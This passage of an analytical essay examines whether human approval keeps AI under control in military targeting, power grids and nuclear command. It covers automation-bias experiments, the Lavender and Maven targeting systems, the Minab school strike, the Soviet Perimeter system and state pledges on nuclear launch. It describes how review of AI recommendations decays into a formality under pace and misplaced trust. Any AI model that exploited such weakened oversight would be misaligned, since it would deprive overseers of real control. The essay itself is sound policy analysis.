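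Ordinary engineering practice can lead operators to accept AI for advice but not for control. An operator may catch a bad recommendation before it does any harm, but can respond to a bad action only after it has happened. A model that takes five seconds to answer could help plan tomorrow's maintenance, but it could not disconnect a faulty line in a tenth of a second. An engineer who refused to use it as a relay would be objecting to its speed, and would presumably refuse an equally slow conventional computer.

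Conventional protection equipment acts alone, and nobody expects a person to approve each shutdown. Asking for a human in the loop when AI does a similar job therefore holds AI to a stricter standard. The justification is that engineers can't test a learned model as thoroughly as a relay or predict its behaviour as well. This objection is to unproven AI control, so it should weaken if better testing or long experience makes the model more predictable.

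It is less clear what evidence would be enough. CISA and its partners advise owners to set performance thresholds below which a plant returns to non-AI control, but they don't offer a matching threshold above which people could safely reduce their oversight. Without one, oversight meant as a temporary precaution could become permanent. The NRC's new reactor rules come closer by relaxing operator licensing for plants shown to stay safe without human action, though that depends on the reactor's design and not on trust in AI.

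Official documents are also limited as evidence of motive. An engineer who simply disliked the idea of a machine in charge would probably still write about latency and failure modes, because regulators and managers accept those reasons. How people act as results accumulate is better evidence. Google's developers started with narrow limits and planned to widen them, and its operators wanted less manual work. If a utility insisted on approving every action of a controller that had performed well for ten years under varied conditions, concerns about liability or jobs would be a more likely explanation than doubts about reliability.

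## When human approval becomes a formality

Many people who oppose AI control see AI that only advises as a safe compromise. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that "the critical distinction" is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Newswav reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, promised during the 2026 war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The compromise is safe only if the person who approves a recommendation would notice a bad one.

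### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, as Patriot crews did in 2003 when they fired at friendly aircraft. They may also do nothing because the machine gave no warning, as Ohio grid operators did later that year when their alarm software froze. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject automated advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

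Better software makes fewer errors, but it can worsen automation bias, so a reviewer may be more likely to approve each error that remains. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

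### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft.

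In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to use it. Participants also followed the AI more often when the round was difficult (by about 3.5 percentage points) and when the AI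 had been extensively tested (by about 1.7 points).

But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many of them had good reason to accept help. The estimate for people with the most background in AI is also uncertain, because few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

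*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. The paper compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

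| Result in the easier rounds with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the middle row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's preparation than the public did. Across all rounds, the cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The public switched about equally often in every case.

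Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 702 members of the public each completed five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in about four-ninths of them. That makes about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

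The finding about wrong advice is stronger, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, and five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill to adjust for. The cadets were also all at an American academy in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The results show that automation bias varies between groups. But the cadets took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a little course credit, which doesn't show how well an officer checks targets in the tenth hour of a shift.

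### Ten minutes or one

Suppose five reviewers work ten-hour shifts checking an AI's recommendations. Together they have 3,000 minutes a day, which gives them 10 minutes for each of 300 recommendations but only 1 minute for each of 3,000. Suppose also that 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and that the reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors when they have 10 minutes per recommendation but 20 percent when they have 1.

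| | Slow pace | Fast pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations a day | 300 | 3,000 |
| Time for each | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 300 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 24 | 60 |
| Errors they approve | 6 | 240 |

With ten times as many recommendations, reviewers approve 40 times as many errors, because they also miss four times as large a share of the errors. To bring approved errors back down to 6 a day at the faster pace, the AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.25 percent, assuming reviewers didn't become less careful as it improved. Hiring 45 more reviewers would restore the 10 minutes per recommendation, but they would still approve 60 errors a day.

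A person approves every recommendation at both speeds, so the AI is advisory in both cases. The fast reviewers are still useful because they stop 60 errors a day that a fully automatic system would carry out. But an organisation that uses their presence to justify producing ten times as many recommendations could do far more harm than before.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported for +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about three weeks of ten-hour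 days.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Based on a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders required before accepting a target. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) still presents the case as a warning about overreliance, citing reports that operators often treated the system's output as if it were a human decision.

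The explanation about confidence is only partly reassuring. A commander who lowers the required confidence can add thousands of names to a list with one decision. He has judged how many mistakes to accept, but has not considered any individual on the list. Analysts can make up for this by examining each name carefully, but if they don't, the software chooses the people and humans have set only the required confidence.

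### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested routes and munitions. Maven therefore automated much of the work of gathering and analysing information and narrowing the options, while people made the final choice.

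American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. According to Just Security, the first day's total was ten times what the US military could process before Maven. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, though several teams could have worked at once and planners could have examined many of the targets before the war.

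Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an Army corps that, using Maven before the war, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the others were copying data between systems, this is a large gain in efficiency, but it may also remove people who noticed mistakes as they copied.

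Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that operators' time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small". The Pentagon has not published how long operators spent on each target, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the war's pace matched the fast pace in the invented example.

Outsiders can't say exactly which software did what. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

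### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American officials have confirmed US involvement to reporters, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

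The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Air Force Times described. The school had its own website. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, recounts that the UN mission also rejected the idea that the missiles hit the school by accident during an attack on the base, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. These findings don't settle what part AI played, because an attacker can aim at a building while wrongly believing it is military.

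Most claims about AI's role come from anonymous officials. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven listed it as a recommended target. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

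Other officials said an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

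Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* is compatible with the account above, although the two sound like opposites. People left an old label in a database, Maven apparently repeated it, and people approved the target. If the officials are right, the staff expected the software to catch old data, while its maker considered that the military's job. The staff would then have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, as the Ohio grid operators did. None of these accounts describes Maven ordering or launching the attack.

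Reviewers might not have saved the school even with more time. Semafor points out that their information was outdated, which gave them little reason to doubt the target, and studying the same record for longer would have taught them nothing new. A recent satellite image would have helped more, since commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. To catch this kind of error, a reviewer needs evidence from a different source than the one behind the recommendation, and enough time to examine it.

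### Delegation under the name of advice

The strike was still under investigation when Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Critics said the concern went beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

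The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission also cannot pass laws, so the hearing is better evidence of what human rights groups and researchers worry about than of what Congress is likely to do.

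Their warning shows a weakness in resistance that focuses on control. Suppose an army cancels an autonomous drone after public protests and buys targeting software instead. The software produces 3,000 recommendations a day, and the five reviewers from the invented example approve nearly all of them. The army has done what the protesters asked, because a person now makes every decision. But those who wanted a human to weigh each death have a reviewer who spends a minute on each recommendation, and those who feared mistakes have reviewers who miss four out of five. Those worried about the responsibility gap have someone to hold responsible, though perhaps only a junior officer who had no realistic chance of catching the error.

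Human approval could become a formality without any deception. In the nine-country survey, support was higher for AI that identifies targets than for AI that destroys enemy units by itself, so a government that keeps a person in the process is following public opinion. Each later increase in speed is a technical improvement to a system people have already accepted, so the government doesn't need to announce it and opponents have no obvious moment to object.

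Opponents also need to know what the software does. Early in the war, the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. People can evidently object to AI that only recommends, but in this case they did so after the children had died. Following the Minab strike, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon demanding answers, and the House letter asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

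### Keeping the review real

Defenders of advisory AI can reply that these are failures of management, which training, time limits and audits can fix. The West Point results give some support to training but don't prove that it works. Its effects also have to last, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake could lose the habit of looking for one, much as Patriot crews lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

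A minimum review time would directly address the problem of pace. In the invented example, a ten-minute rule would force the army to hire 45 more reviewers or accept only 300 recommendations a day. Commanders would resist the cap in wartime because speed is one of the main reasons they bought the software. Just Security notes that Senate proposals in 2026 relied heavily on human judgment but left open how much time, information and independence operators need.

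Audits would take less work. If the five fast reviewers approve every correct recommendation, they approve 2,940 a day, of which 240 are wrong. An auditor could pick 100 of these approvals at random and check each for 10 minutes, for a total of about 17 hours. The sample would contain about eight errors, and at the catch rate of slow review, the auditor would find six or seven. The audit would come too late to save anyone already killed, but the army would learn within a day that its review was failing.

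Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, a military can't know whether its AI is making things better or worse. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that no evidence shows Maven made targeting more accurate or less harmful. Deaths can rise for other reasons, such as more strikes or looser rules, and only careful records could separate these from the effect of the software.

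An audit does little good if the organisation under scrutiny can postpone it, and the aftermath of the Minab school strike is discouraging. The US military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, but more than 120 days later, AP (2026) found no final public account of what had happened. In mid-July, military leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

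Central Command tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI that compares every proposed target with recent satellite images might well have identified the school, but one that searches only the main database would have found the same old label and given the reviewers another reason to trust it.

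Infrastructure operators can check advice afterwards more easily than armies can. If software rates a transformer as sound and it fails a month later, the utility's engineers can inspect it and compare what they find with the software's assessment. The utility also pays for the repair, so it has a reason to find out what went wrong. An army may never learn who was inside a building it destroyed, and it may prefer not to find out.

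## Nuclear launch decisions

Human approval can become a formality when an army strikes a thousand targets a day. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are far rarer and more dangerous, and governments guard them more closely. Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over these decisions. But for decades machines have done much of the work before and after the decision, and the Soviet Union built a system that came close to making the decision itself.

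### From a sensor to a launch order

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missile once it has risen above the horizon. Computers filter the signals, calculate the missile's track and estimate where it will land. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real and, if they think it may be, alert the country's leaders. The leaders can choose a prepared plan or wait. Their staff turn a decision to launch into a coded order, and crews in missile bunkers, submarines and bombers check the code before they fire.

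Information gathering is almost entirely automatic, and officers check the automatic analysis. People decide what to do. If they order a launch, a crew launches the missile, which then guides itself. This process involves many people. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the central command post of Russia's rocket forces is in constant contact with almost 6,000 officers on duty.

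### Perimeter

In the 1970s, Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Combined with the later account by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, his description gives this sequence:

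1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system by sending a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still contact the leadership.
4. If it can't, the authority to launch passes to a small team in a protected bunker.
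5. After a launch order, special rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the signal to fire.
6. The nuclear missiles launch themselves, without their local crews.

The Soviet military tested the last two steps on 13 November 1984. A rocket fired from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

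Accounts differ on how much choice the bunker team had. Blair wrote that the team only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a lower-level official who receives the authority to launch, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three duty officers in the bunker. If those officers could refuse, Perimeter needed their approval to launch, which places it at only level 5 on the ten-step scale. If they only ran the equipment, the General Staff made the last real human decision, perhaps hours before the launch.

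In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman recounts that Soviet planners considered letting computers alone order a nuclear launch but thought it too dangerous. Perimeter, a semi-automatic system, also gave leaders a reason to be patient. A leader who received an uncertain warning no longer had to choose between launching at once, perhaps by mistake, and waiting at the risk of dying before he could give the order. He could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that someone would still retaliate if the attack was real.

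Perimeter could also start a nuclear war by accident. RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false alarm from the system as one of three main routes to such a war. Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact gives some protection, but a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow might trigger the sensors and cut off the leadership at the same moment.

The United States responded to the same fear by giving more people the authority to launch. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it to military commanders for certain circumstances, which Blair says included a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were close to Perimeter's, but an American officer had to judge whether they were met.

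### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, decided that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. No missiles arrived. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov later said that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. He had helped set up the system and knew its weaknesses. He therefore relied on information that the satellites' computers did not use.

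The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the chance of war. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as true. In a crisis that raises the chance to one in 100, the same alarm is about ten times as likely to be true as false. An officer therefore has to estimate the danger of war before interpreting the alarm. In September 1983, that danger was heightened because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner.

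The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to help estimate that danger. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selected data that mostly confirmed their suspicions of the United States. This bias contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Although VRYAN had no authority to launch weapons, it could make a false alarm more convincing to the people who had that authority.

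Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error that an automatic launch system would have acted on. It is weaker evidence that people are generally good at catching such errors. Petrov thought that other officers on his shift rota would have reported an attack. He also had no power to launch, so his superiors might have stopped the mistake if he had not. And because no real attack has come, an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have a perfect record so far. Engineers could also program a computer to distrust a five-missile attack that no radar confirms, but only if they thought of that case beforehand.

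### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the public commitments made up to July 2026. As worded, these commitments cover different parts of the launch decision process.

| Date | Who | What stays under human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
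| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in the defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

The three Western governments made the broadest promise because theirs also covers "informing" a decision, which includes assessing warnings of an attack. The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so software could still produce the warning, draw up the options and recommend one. Congress set a policy, weaker than a ban, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

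The United States kept this limit after its change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing and for executing the president's decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a later understanding between Donald Trump and Xi that covers military AI in general. In June a Senate committee went further than the 2025 act and approved a bill that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include one senator's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and it was uncertain whether the bill would pass Congress (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

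Russia's position is harder to interpret. In its 2026 statement, Russia mentioned strict oversight by the highest political and military leaders, but in 2024 it opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the law does not define it. The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Perimeter is compatible with the 2026 statement if officers in the bunker make the final choice, but hard to reconcile with it if they only run the equipment.

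None of the nuclear-armed states supported a stricter text at the United Nations. In its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any AI in it. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command.

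That objection suggests that these governments are willing to give up machine launch but want to keep AI elsewhere in their nuclear systems. The US military's plan for linking its forces through shared data, known as JADC2, uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the plan also calls for connecting nuclear command to this network. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists strategic warning and targeting among functions that AI can improve, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds planning and predictive maintenance. None of the commitments clearly forbids these uses.

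Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. A leader with minutes to decide might receive a list of attack options from a program that left out every diplomatic response, and automation bias could lead the leader to assume the list was complete. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. This kind of automation would favour restraint because it could block an action but not start one.

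### Why the limit has lasted

Outsiders know about this limit mainly from what governments say, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machine launch but have not formally committed to renouncing it. If the limit is real, there are three plausible explanations for why it has lasted.

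A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, and nobody could call the missiles back. The scale of the disaster only partly explains the resistance to AI control, because a reactor meltdown is also a disaster and engineers let machines act alone to prevent one. The two cases differ in which error is worse. A needless reactor shutdown does little harm, so the machine should act when the evidence is unclear. An unnecessary launch could start the war that the weapons were meant to deter, while a late launch may lose little if the country can still retaliate. A launch system should therefore wait when the evidence is unclear, and requiring a person's approval ensures that it does.

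This reasoning applies to some conventional weapons. A drone hunting fighters in a town can usually wait for human approval, and a mistaken strike can kill a family, but a warship under attack may sink if it waits. On a power grid, the same reasoning mostly supports automation, since a utility can reconnect customers if a relay cuts them off needlessly. It would support requiring human approval for a switching action that might destroy large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

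Missile submarines make it easier for nuclear states to wait before launching. An enemy can't reliably find them at sea, so a country that loses its bombers and land-based missiles can still strike back days later. Britain has kept at least one on patrol since 1969. But submarines don't protect a country's leaders, which helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted Perimeter despite its large submarine fleet. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

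If submarines explain the limit, the limit should be weakest in countries without a secure submarine fleet. North Korea fits this pattern. A law it passed in 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a computer. The explanation has little relevance to most conventional fighting or to power grids, because the response to an attack on a ship or a failing grid cannot wait for days.

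Leaders may also want to keep the power for themselves. An American president who let a computer decide would give up the office's greatest authority. Yet presidents delegated some of that authority to officers for decades, and Soviet leaders arranged for theirs to pass to officers in a bunker. Leaders in both countries seem to have cared most about keeping the decision while they were alive and able to communicate.

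A leader might even gain influence by handing the launch decision to AI. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to two drivers speeding towards each other, in which one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. In 2023, they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its forces. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when AI would launch the strike automatically than when Vladimir Putin would decide. In the AI scenario, 20 percent strongly opposed NATO using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 percent in the Putin scenario.

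A sentence in the first survey stressed that a computer would make the final decision, which probably enlarged the effect. The researchers removed it for a second public survey and a survey of 117 members of the British parliament, and found only inconsistent support across the three studies. A real government would also have to convince its enemy that it had switched the system on. Still, the results mean that a desire for power could weaken the limit as well as protect it.

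The desire to keep power explains even less of the resistance to automating conventional weapons, because presidents rarely choose individual targets and would lose little by automating the choice. Officers and grid controllers would lose more if a machine took over their work, but they have less say over policy than a president has over nuclear weapons. The difference between the two errors seems the best of the three explanations, since it holds for countries with few submarines and for leaders who have already shared their authority.

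### Shrinking warning times

Some strategists think the limit will become too dangerous to keep. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond, and that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to detect and assess an attack and another 5 minutes to send and carry out an order. A missile that arrives after 30 minutes leaves the president 20 minutes to decide, but one that arrives after 12 minutes leaves 2. An enemy who thinks the president will be too slow might be tempted to strike first.

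Deciding faster doesn't help if a stealthy missile evades the sensors, because a computer that relies on them won't detect the attack either. The computer could respond after the explosion, as Perimeter was meant to, but by then speed matters much less than whether anyone survives to give the order. A country can use submarines, tougher communications and officers with authority to act to preserve its ability to retaliate, and none of these requires a machine to make the decision.

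Automatic launch on warning would also turn a false alarm from a faulty sensor into a nuclear attack. AI might reduce false alarms by comparing more data than officers can, but engineers have no data from real nuclear wars to train or test it on. An enemy could also tamper with the data it uses. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out around a trillion dollars of value within minutes. Stock prices later recovered, whereas the deaths from a mistaken nuclear launch would be permanent.

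Retaliation depends heavily on submarines staying hidden. AI that combined signals from many underwater sensors might one day help an enemy track them. Leaders who feared losing their submarines in a first strike would have less reason to wait before launching, and the case for an automatic response would be stronger.

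## Limits set by companies, defence ministries, legislatures and treaties

Governments have relied mainly on promises to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions. For other weapons, opponents of AI control have sought firmer limits in company policies, ministry rules, national laws and treaties. Some take years of negotiation to change, while a single official can change others with a signature.

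### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 so that AI could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, which analysts had been searching by eye. Google supplied some of the software. When word spread inside the company in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff it would let the contract lapse the following year. Days later it published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

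The Google employees objected to AI that only gave advice. The company had assured them that the software flagged images for people to review, but many thought better detection would lead to more strikes. They objected before anyone had linked Google's software to a death, unlike the critics of the targeting software used against Iran.

Their protest led other companies to take over the work on Maven, and the project grew into the system that helped plan the strikes on Iran.

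In February 2025, Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years. It did so in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google's leaders could make and withdraw the promises without anyone else's consent.

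### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic used its contracts to limit what customers could do with its Claude models. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using the models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

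The ban on autonomous warfare restricts AI control. The ban on surveillance also covers AI used for advice, because a program that searches people's records and flags suspicious people to an official has no power to act against them. Neither ban stopped officers from using Claude to help find targets, and the military was using Claude inside Maven when the war with Iran began.

In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products by 2 September. The designation also restricted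 defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence and offered to help with research on making them reliable. Better technology would weaken his objection to these weapons, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance, which was that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

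The Pentagon said it had no wish to do either thing. It objected that a supplier wanted to decide how the armed forces used a product they had bought, when the law and the chain of command already governed that. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the government's central point is that it has a right not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

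That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere. A commander can't stop mid-battle to ask whether a planned use breaches a contract, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to make defence policy. But it is a weaker reason for the designation, which went further than ending the contract. Congress passed the 2018 law behind the designation mainly out of concern that foreign suppliers might sabotage or spy on government systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

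The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding that Claude presented a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review. The judges ruled on the department's power to exclude a supplier and did not decide whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons.

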